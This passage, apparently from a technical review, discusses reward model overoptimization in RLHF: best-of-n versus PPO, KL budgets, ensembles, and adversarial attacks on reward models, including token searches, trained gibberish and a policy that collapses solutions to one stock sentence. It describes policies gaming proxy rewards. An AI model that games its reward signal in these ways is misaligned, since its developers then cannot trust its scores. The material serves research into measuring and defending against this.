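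Each proxy then faced best-of-n, with the KL divergence computed from n, and training with PPO, with no KL penalty in the main runs.

The gold model makes mistakes too. For a riddle whose answer is a sponge, the paper lists the responses that best-of-n chose using a 12-million-parameter proxy. Best-of-10 returned the right answer. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the right answer. Scores on single questions vary erratically like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

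### The two fitted curves

Let $d = \sqrt{K}$. The square root is convenient because the ceiling on reward gain derived earlier is proportional to it. With gold reward set to zero for the starting policy, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Each attack has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which vary with the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward climbs and $\beta$ how soon the proxy's errors take over. The researchers found these forms by trying candidates against the data, not by deriving them. Some algebra gives the shape of each curve:

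| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of d at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

The evidence for the best-of-n curve is stronger. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The curve predicted the new results well, though the extrapolation was fairly short, because 60 times as many samples raised $d$ only from 2.43 to 3.16.

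The researchers chose the reinforcement learning curve after seeing all the data. They checked that a fit to the low-KL part of each run extrapolated to the rest, but that is a weaker test because the later data had already influenced the choice of form. The curve also has an infinite slope at zero, which the square-root bound rules out for any reward without heavy tails, and they acknowledge that it probably fails near the starting point. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope at zero finite, but the resulting curve extrapolated substantially worse.

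For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ depends on the unit, because switching from nats to bits changes $\log d$ by a constant. Coefficients from two papers are therefore comparable only if both measured KL divergence in the same unit.

Gao and colleagues also use the curve to predict the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model between rounds of training. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and $d$ adds up across rounds, splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds raises the final gold reward by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. The paper did not test this prediction. The assumption about $d$ also affects how budgets should be reported. Under it, four rounds of 1 nat each would leave the policy at $d = 4$, which is 16 nats from where it started, while summing the KL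 divergences of the rounds would give 4 nats.

### Why equal KL divergence is not equal pressure

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward and to do the same damage. The table compares the two methods at equal KL divergence, using coefficients invented to reproduce this pattern ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.15$ for reinforcement learning).

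| KL divergence (nats) | Equivalent n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.17 |
| 100 | out of reach | out of reach | 1.55 |

At 16 nats, best-of-n has lost its entire gain while the trained policy is still improving. The trained policy peaks at about 106 nats and then declines, so its improvement at 16 nats does not show that this reward model is safe to train against.

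Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method searches. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, whereas each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced. This explains why KL divergence grows quickly during training, but not why reward rises less per nat. A likelier reason for that is that training changes the policy in ways that don't affect the score, which best-of-n avoids.

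"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives two reasons not to compare methods by KL divergence. A policy can change in ways that add KL divergence without affecting either reward, so the measure overstates how heavy an attack training is. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal at little KL divergence, in which case the measure understates the attack. For example, at 1.675 nats, a trained policy could write the exploit with probability $e^{-20}$ millions of times as often as best-of-n. The paper's experiment measured average gold reward with ordinary PPO and found the pattern that the first reason predicts, but it doesn't rule out a rare exploit at low KL divergence.

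The published conference version is a little more cautious, saying only that such changes "may exist". It also names the square root of KL divergence as the inadequate measure, but this makes no practical difference, since two policies with the same KL divergence also have the same square root.

Within one method, the trends against KL divergence were clean, and the peak hardly depended on the size of the policy. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable axis for comparing reward models under the same attack. But if one laboratory trained against its reward model with reinforcement learning and another ran best-of-n against its own, equal KL divergence is little evidence of which model faced the harder test.

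### Proxy reward as the axis

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both try to raise the proxy reward, so proxy reward is a natural alternative to KL divergence as a unit of attack effort. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence.

Let $g(s)$ be the average gold reward of the reference policy's responses with proxy score $s$. A method that selects responses by proxy score alone has an average gold reward equal to the average of $g(s)$ over the scores of its responses. If $g$ is linear, this average depends only on the average proxy reward, so all such methods fall on the same curve of gold reward against proxy reward, whatever their KL divergence.

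The line is straight if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected gold gain is then a fixed fraction of the proxy gain:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is 75% at every level of pressure. Such noise can shrink the gain but never make gold reward fall, so another kind of error must have caused the falls they observed. They mainly blame responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

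Training can move a policy off the shared curve because it changes the kinds of responses the policy gives at a given score. Suppose a proxy favors long answers, and the reference policy's long answers also tend to be more informative. Best-of-n then tends to pick long, informative answers, while training might teach the policy to pad its answers.

In the experiment, reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n did, so it needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold reward. It later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. So even when the two methods are compared by proxy reward, which one looks better depends on how far the comparison extends.

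The axis works less well across reward models, because each has its own scale. Gao and colleagues shifted each proxy's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, then rescaled them to predict the gold model's preferences as well as possible. This method requires a gold model that gives probabilities as well as winners. It also sets the scale using ordinary pairs of responses, but an attack ends up with extreme responses.

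Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores under the reference policy is simpler, but it doesn't make the pressure equal either. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 3 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 4.5 nats. If the reward model gives the $e^{-20}$ exploit a score 50 standard deviations above average, a policy can gain 3 by writing it 6% of the time, at about 1 nat. The policy needs a much smaller change to reach the same proxy reward under the worse reward model, because that model's error inflates the score. Proxy reward also stops measuring pressure once a bounded score reaches its maximum, as it did within 100 training steps for the Qwen process reward model.

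*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing mean proxy reward with mean gold reward misses differences among high-scoring responses, which influence training most. It compares the full distributions of the two rewards, after a standardization that treats reward functions as equal if they would rank policies the same way. This could help compare reward models on different scales, but it measures disagreement between reward functions rather than attack effort.

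### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues also trained a policy with several strengths of KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty gave more proxy reward at the same KL divergence. Theory predicts this, since the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty gets the most proxy reward possible for its KL divergence. But gold reward at a given KL divergence did not change measurably. For gold reward, the penalty acted like early stopping, because the policy followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence but stopped at a smaller divergence.

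The measured effect of the penalty therefore depends on the choice between the two candidate units. The penalized and unpenalized policies earn the same gold reward at equal KL divergence, but the penalized policy has the larger shortfall in gold reward at equal proxy reward.

The result surprised readers of the forum post announcing the paper. One commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning and best-of-n must produce different policies, because the proxy scores them differently at the same KL divergence, even though the gold model scores them the same. The commenter also argued that the gold scores should stop matching as proxies improve. A near-perfect proxy would score outputs almost as the gold model does, so a gain in proxy reward would also be a gain in gold reward.

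In reply, Gao and colleagues guessed that strongly penalized runs exploit the proxy further during the many extra steps they need to reach the same KL divergence, and that this effect might disappear with good enough reward models. They had claimed equivalence because the curves overlapped, and had no data at hand on how far apart the two kinds of policy were. They had seen the same behavior in other environments, but not under all hyperparameters, and they were less confident in this result than in the others.

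Another reader asked why they chose KL divergence. They answered that earlier work used it and that it puts a hard limit on how much a policy's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) can change. But the limit applies only to an average, so a rare response such as the $e^{-20}$ exploit can still become far more likely.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives evidence that gold reward can depend on more than KL divergence even within reinforcement learning. Its method, BSPO, tries to keep the policy's responses similar to those in the reward model's training data, instead of keeping the policy near its starting point. BSPO avoided overoptimization even at larger KL divergences, while runs with various KL penalties overoptimized at smaller ones. This means that the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks depends on the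 training method as well as the reward model. The early-stopping result is consistent with this, because it concerns different strengths of the same penalty.

The finding also fits the argument in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that a KL penalty shrinks the set of policies training can reach, but that training still maximizes the same flawed proxy within that set.

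*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. The idea is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. In one run, a small Qwen model trained on grade-school math against a language model judge, and the gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed. The gradient penalty prevented the collapse and did better than a KL penalty across the paper's experiments. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and does not cover exploits on broad, flat regions of the proxy reward.

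### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy without a reward model, adjusting it so that its own probabilities predict which response people preferred. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, which differ in their loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL constraint. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

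The policy serves as its own reward model in these methods. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the constraint, the implied reward of a response is

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The average of this over the policy's own responses is exactly $\lambda K$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the proxy reward and the KL divergence are therefore the same measure in different units, so plotting win rate against proxy reward would add no information.

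Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, as in ordinary training against a reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in $K$. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The data therefore support the rise and fall but are not enough to choose between these two curves.

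Constraint strength was a poor substitute for measured KL divergence. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did and overoptimized almost immediately. Models trained with IPO generally moved less than those trained with the other two methods. With weak constraints, most runs did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as KL divergence kept rising.

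Policy size mattered much more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. That makes sense because a larger policy in this setting is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models were more robust in the earlier experiment too.

Rafailov and colleagues also show why the training loss can't be used in place of a KL budget. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and a dataset in which one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. The DPO loss is at its minimum both for a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B and for one that always gives C, which nobody compared. If the reference policy gives C 1% of the time and otherwise splits evenly between A and B, the first policy's KL divergence from it is 0.01 nats and the second's is 4.6 nats.

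### Newer models and algorithms

Later studies have repeated parts of the original experiment. Aouad and colleagues ran best-of-n against current proxies but did not train a policy. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with GRPO, a newer algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. When the policies were trained against a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, quality peaked and then declined steadily.

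*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new training algorithm with PPO on a summarization task and a dialogue task. It varies the KL penalty and plots the reward model's score against KL divergence at the end of training. The two algorithms gave nearly the same curve, which suggests that KL divergence can be comparable across similar training algorithms. However, the plotted score is a proxy reward. The early-stopping result shows that policies with the same gold reward can have different proxy rewards, so policies with the same proxy reward may also have different gold rewards.

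Aminian and colleagues cite earlier work in which best-of-n often had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than KL-penalized reinforcement learning. This agrees with the original finding about efficiency, but win rate is a weak measure of harm.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the full comparison with current models, in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning and best-of-n attack the same proxies, with a separate gold reward and results plotted against KL divergence. Evidence for the size of the gap between the two methods therefore comes mostly from GPT-3-era models and PPO with mostly default settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give different trends. The direction of the gap in proxy reward is safer to assume, at least for scores without heavy tails, because best-of-n already gets close to the highest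 proxy reward possible at a given KL divergence. There is no similar argument for which method lowers gold reward more at a given KL divergence.

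## How the choice of budget changes which reward model looks most robust

Most comparisons of reward models use a single budget, such as best-of-64 or 200 training steps. If the robustness curves of two reward models cross, which one looks more robust depends on whether the budget falls before or after the crossing. The ranking can also change with the kind of attack, or when the same stated budget puts more optimization pressure on some reward models than on others.

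### Curves that cross

Gao and colleagues modeled gold reward under best-of-n as $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. As an invented example, reward model A has $\alpha = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.2$, and reward model B has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| KL divergence (nats) | Equivalent n | Gold reward, model A | Gold reward, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
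| 3.17 | 64 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 148 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | 1.60 |

Model A gives more gold reward than model B below 4 nats and less above that. Gold reward peaks at 1.25 for A and 1.6 for B. A's lead never exceeds 0.1, so a tester who stops at best-of-64 would find them nearly tied, with A slightly ahead. At 16 nats, A gives half as much gold reward as B. Two curves of this form cross at most once for $d > 0$, at $d = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B)/(\beta_A - \beta_B)$, and only if the reward model with the larger $\alpha$ also has the larger $\beta$.

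The analysis by Gui and colleagues gives a reason to expect the ranking of reward models to reverse as the budget grows. In their setup, the proxy reward equals a bounded gold reward plus an independent error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the gold reward of best-of-n climbs toward its maximum as n grows. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the gold reward eventually falls back to the reference policy's average, because the highest scores then come from large errors and carry no information about quality. A higher correlation between proxy and gold delays this fall but doesn't prevent it. A heavy-tailed reward model with a high correlation can therefore give the higher gold reward at small n, but it must eventually fall behind a model with bell-curve errors, even one with a much lower correlation.

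Gold reward may not start to fall until n is very large. In simulations up to n = 512, it eventually fell for all the errors with very heavy tails, but it was still rising for errors with only slightly heavy tails. Ordinary accuracy is also a poor predictor of the fall. In one simulated case where gold reward fell at large n, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

Gui and colleagues also bound the gap in gold reward between two reward models that treat all but the top 1% of responses alike. The gap is at most $1 - 0.99^n$ of the full range of gold reward, which is 4% at n = 4, 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64.

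*APLOT* (2025) ran best-of-n from 0 to 5 nats against a set of reward models, using responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The curves for several of them leveled off or declined past 2 nats (about n = 19), while the curve for the paper's own method kept rising. A comparison at best-of-16 would have stopped just before this difference appeared.

The ranking also depends on whether reward models are compared by proxy score or gold score. In a best-of-n test up to n = 405, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) found that, of three reward models, the one with the highest proxy scores had the lowest gold scores. Both papers compare their own method with rivals, so they give stronger evidence that the curves separate than about which method is best.

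Switching from nats to samples doesn't change these rankings, because the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) relies on this when it treats the pressure at a given n as the same for all reward models. That is nearly right, except for reward models that often give tied scores. A change of unit can reorder reward models only if the conversion differs between them, as it does for training steps.

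### Attacks that search different text

The clearest reversal comes from *Reward Under Attack*, in which Tiwari and colleagues applied increasing pressure to three process reward models, two from Skywork with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and one from Qwen with 7 billion. For the Skywork models, a solution's score is the score after its last step, which estimates the chance of success, while for the Qwen model it is the lowest score of any step.

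The lightest test used fixed rewrites of solutions and covered only the two 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4o made eight kinds of change to the solutions. Four of them, such as rephrasing, kept the reasoning intact, and both models' scores barely changed, with average changes between −0.01 and −0.04. The other four should have lowered the score.

| Change | Average change in score, Qwen 7B | Average change in score, Skywork 7B |
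|---|---|---|
| Pair the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

By these averages, Qwen caught more of the corrupted reasoning, but the paper's prose and table conflict. According to the prose, Skywork reliably penalizes a mismatched question, with most changes near −0.8, and Qwen mostly doesn't. That is hard to reconcile with the table, which lists an average of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for Skywork. A figure caption also describes Qwen as missing false assumptions, but the table lists an average drop of 0.78 for it. It is therefore uncertain which model did better on this test.

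The researchers next used the gradient search to look for one sequence of added tokens that raises the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They then added the same sequence to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME.

| Tokens added | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
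| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| 100, on the 2025 problems (score before in brackets) | 0.924 (0.305) | 0.377 (0.320) | 0.245 (0.287) |

The larger Skywork model gained far less than the small one, and Qwen looks the most robust of the three.

The heaviest test used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 problems, with a process reward model as its only source of reward. Against the small Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. Qwen had best resisted added tokens, but it failed fastest under training, with the score reaching 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropping to 0%.

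Part of the reason is that the policy could replace the whole solution with one stock sentence, while the token search had to keep the flawed steps. The added tokens also came at the very end for Skywork, where the model's final score is read, but between the question and the solution for Qwen. Inserting one token cut Qwen's average score from 0.658 to 0.355, and the search never made up for that drop.

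Training probably also produced a smaller KL divergence than the token search. A chat model might well open an answer with the sentence that the policy settled on, but it would rarely stop there. If the starting policy gave that one-sentence response once in a million times, always giving it would be a divergence of 13.8 nats. A hundred searched tokens at only 3 nats each would add up to 300 nats.

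Several limits apply to this comparison:

- A chance of success and the score of the worst step are different scales, so 0.95 for Skywork and 0.44 for Qwen are not directly comparable.
- Each average in the token test covers eight solutions, so the larger Skywork model's gain of 0.06 on the 2025 problems could be noise.
- The larger Skywork model was not part of the training test, so nobody knows where it would rank there.
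- The policy could hardly solve AIME problems to begin with. The two 2024 exams have 30 problems between them, so 3% to 4% is about one problem. Accuracy had almost no room to fall, and the difference between the two reward models lies in how fast the score rose.

Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the gain against the small Skywork model came from wording. On the 2025 problems, the trained policy scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 for the starting policy. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics cut the score to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from wording. Process reward models had seemed to ignore wording in the tests with fixed rewrites, but those tests used the larger Skywork model. Training may also have produced wordings that the fixed rewrites didn't include.

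Public benchmarks apply even less pressure. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 ranked first with an average score of 84.1, and another Skywork model, built on Qwen3, scored 78.4. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* attacked both, using two mappings to turn the policy's text into gibberish. The table gives the average score of each kind of text and, in brackets, how often it beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

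| Text scored | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 (0%) | −7.9 (1.0%) |
| Gibberish after training, first mapping | 33.6 (97.6%) | 16.9 (97.9%) |
| Gibberish after training, second mapping | 43.8 (100%) | 14.8 (92.9%) |

Each percentage for the trained attacks covers 800 responses to 100 prompts. Before training, gibberish from the second mapping outscored GPT-5's answer on the Llama-based model only 1.1% of the time and averaged a score of −18.2. The reward model therefore doesn't give gibberish high scores in general, and the search found the kinds that it scores too highly.

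Ranking first on the benchmark did not protect a reward model from this attack. It is unclear whether the Qwen-based model is harder to attack. It did slightly better under one mapping, but the attack policies differed, and at least one of eight attempts still succeeded on 94 of the 100 prompts.

A shorter length limit would have hidden the failure. Under the first mapping, the researchers cut the gibberish to various lengths and scored each piece on the Llama-based model. Pieces of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average, with the longest of them at about 7. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average was above 30. An attack trained under a shorter limit might still find another failure.

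The result matters most where outsiders can submit text for scoring. It provides little evidence about ordinary training, where a policy starts from fluent text and nothing scrambles its output.

### Differences smaller than the noise

Some apparent changes in the robustness ranking are too small to trust. Bukharin and colleagues attacked three public reward models with TextFooler, an overtrained policy and Adv-RM's attack policy. The table gives the success rates (%) according to human annotators, based on about 50 pairs per cell, with standard errors in brackets.

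| Attack | Skywork, 27B | Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Nemotron, 340B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 19.6 (5.6) | 13.2 (4.9) | 17.9 (5.2) |
| Overtrained policy | 20.0 (5.7) | 23.6 (6.1) | 17.7 (5.2) |
| Adv-RM's attack policy | 100 (0) | 83.0 (5.1) | 78.9 (5.8) |

The 70-billion-parameter model looks the most robust against TextFooler and the least robust against the overtrained policy. But neither its 6.4-point lead over Skywork on TextFooler (standard error 7.4) nor its 6.0-point deficit to the 340-billion-parameter model under overtraining (standard error 8.0) is distinguishable from zero.

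The only clear difference is that Adv-RM's policy succeeded more often against Skywork than against the other two reward models, by 17 and 21 percentage points, both more than three standard errors. Skywork's standard error of zero is too low, since 50 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 94%, but the difference would still be clear after correcting for this.

Ratings from language model judges, at 128 pairs per cell, show no firm reversal either. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the 70B model was the most robust and Skywork the least under all three attacks. With Llama 405B as the judge, Skywork did worse than the 340B model under Adv-RM's policy (99% against 82%) and better under overtraining (14% against 19%), but the overtraining gap is about one standard error.

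The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of attack. Adv-RM's policy succeeded against the 70B model 83% of the time according to people, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. Against the 340B model, all three rates were between 76% and 82%. People therefore found the two reward models about equally weak, but the 70B model looked far stronger when Llama 405B was the judge. This may be because the 70B model and Llama 405B both come from the Llama family and share some errors. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may fool judges too.

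### Selection and training disagree

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, in the hope that their errors differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and ensembles of five reward models. The members differed only in the random seed of their final training. In some runs, they mislabeled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

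"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" combines the scores of several reward models by taking their average, their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, the lowest score and the penalized average showed no overoptimization, but the plain average overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

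Under PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious ensemble rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Someone who tested only best-of-n would conclude that cautious ensembles solve the problem. The PPO runs reached much larger KL divergences, with most ending below 150 nats, so the difference from best-of-n could come from the larger divergence, the kinds of text that training reaches, or both.

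Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more negative conclusion. Using human preference data, they compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained network, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward.

With best-of-64 on a summarization task, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time for a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90.0% for an ensemble with separate pretraining. Training produced much larger gaps between reward models. The table shows gold reward on a dialogue task after 20,000 steps of PPO at each KL penalty, for single reward models and for averaged ensembles with separate pretraining.

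| KL penalty coefficient | Single, 220M | Ensemble, 220M | Single, 3B | Ensemble, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.55 |

At the strongest penalty, all four reward models are within 0.12 of each other, and a tester might reasonably choose the one that needs the least compute. At the weakest penalty in the table, the best and worst are 2.9 apart. On the summarization task, the single 3B model was ahead of the ensemble by 0.01 at a penalty coefficient of 0.3 but behind by 0.64 at 0.01.

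Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that ensembles didn't prevent because their members shared the same mistake. On the dialogue task, about half of the trained policy's answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Once a search reaches text that every member overrates, combining their scores doesn't help. Later work summarized in *UMM-RM* (2025) has mostly reduced the compute ensembles need, for example by sharing one network among several scoring heads or by averaging the weights of several reward models.

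Malik and colleagues compared selection and training across many more reward models. They scored 113 of them on their benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general knowledge. Average benchmark score and average best-of-16 performance had a correlation of 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to best-of-16 performance.

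They also trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is an open model built on Llama 3.1 and averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The last two columns are based on different task sets, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
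| Two from the policy's family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models beat all the others under best-of-16, but under PPO each did worse than all nine in the first row and improved the starting policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. PPO results hardly differed among the nine, and the one with the lowest benchmark score finished within half a point of the best.

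Across all 17 reward models, the best-of-16 and PPO scores have a correlation of 0.85, but this comes almost entirely from the three models trained on reversed preferences, which did badly at nearly everything. Without those three, the correlation is −0.54. Including a few very bad reward models can therefore make selection and training appear to agree strongly, even if they disagree about every model a developer would consider using.

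Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the policy and the reward model. They found that reward models slightly favor text from the model they were built on. In best-of-16, every candidate comes from the starting policy, so this bias has little effect on which one is chosen, whereas training can move the policy toward whatever the reward model favors. This explanation is plausible but untested. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. Liu, Bo and colleagues found on RewardHackBench that averages can also hide weak spots within a single static test.

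### Score spread, and telling the causes apart

Differences in the spread of scores can reverse a ranking even when the curves against KL divergence stay the same. Suppose that curves like those of models A and B also describe training, and that KL divergence grows with the square of the step count. Model B's scores vary less, so the policy trained against it moves more slowly, reaching $d = t/200$ after $t$ steps, compared with $t/100$ for model A.

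After 300 training steps, A looks better, with a gold reward of 1.20 against 0.98 for B. But A has used 9 nats of KL divergence and B only 2.25, and at 9 nats B would give 1.50. The two curves cross at 4 nats when plotted against KL, but at about 343 steps when plotted against training steps, by which point A has used nearly 12 nats and B about 3.

Coste and colleagues trained their policies for 3,000 steps, but gave those trained against the largest reward models 6,000 because these policies improved more slowly. Stopping every policy at 3,000 steps would have tested the largest reward models less severely.

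A fixed penalty coefficient has the same weakness, and Eisenstein and colleagues' published scores allow a rough estimate of its size. On the summarization task, best-of-64 raised a reward model's own average score by 1.39 for the 220M models and by 2.21 for the 3B models. Best-of-64 selects the same percentiles at any scale, so the 220M models' scores have about 63% of the spread of the 3B models' scores. If the square-root bound roughly describes where training settles, KL divergence at a given coefficient grows with the square of the spread, and policies trained against the 3B models should have reached about 2.5 times the KL divergence of those trained against the 220M models. The 220M models still did worse, so they would probably look even worse at equal KL divergence.

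The three causes produce different patterns. Crossing curves appear within a single attack as the budget grows. If the order of the reward models changes when runs are plotted against steps or penalty coefficients, but not when the same runs are plotted against KL divergence, the likely cause is score spread, which doesn't affect best-of-n. If two attacks still rank the reward models differently at matched KL divergence, they are probably reaching different text, and the quickest check is to read the highest-scoring responses from each attack.

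For the process reward models, the responses are enough to answer the question, because the token search could not have produced the policy's single sentence. The answer is less certain for the Llama-based reward models. PPO used the same penalty coefficient of 0.05 for all 17 reward models, and rerunning the mismatched ones at 0.0325 did not remove the gap. A modest difference in KL divergence is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but a large one cannot be ruled out without the KL divergence of each trained policy.

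## How to state a budget so that results can be compared

Researchers who test image classifiers faced the same problem years earlier. Their budget, ε, caps the size of an attacker's change to an image, which can be measured with several norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value in the image, the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed.

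### Lessons from image classifiers

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend plotting attack success against the budget and extending the axis until the attack succeeds every time. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with a picture of something else, so an unlimited attack that fails is faulty, and its failures at small budgets are no evidence that the classifier is robust. They also recommend doubling the number of search iterations. If the success rate goes up, the search had stopped too early.

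*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. In its example, a classifier predicts a label from one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features that each lean slightly toward it. Relying on the strong feature protects against tiny changes to every feature but not one large change, while relying on the weak features does the reverse. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than guessing. On two standard image datasets, training against several kinds of change at once usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each kind alone.

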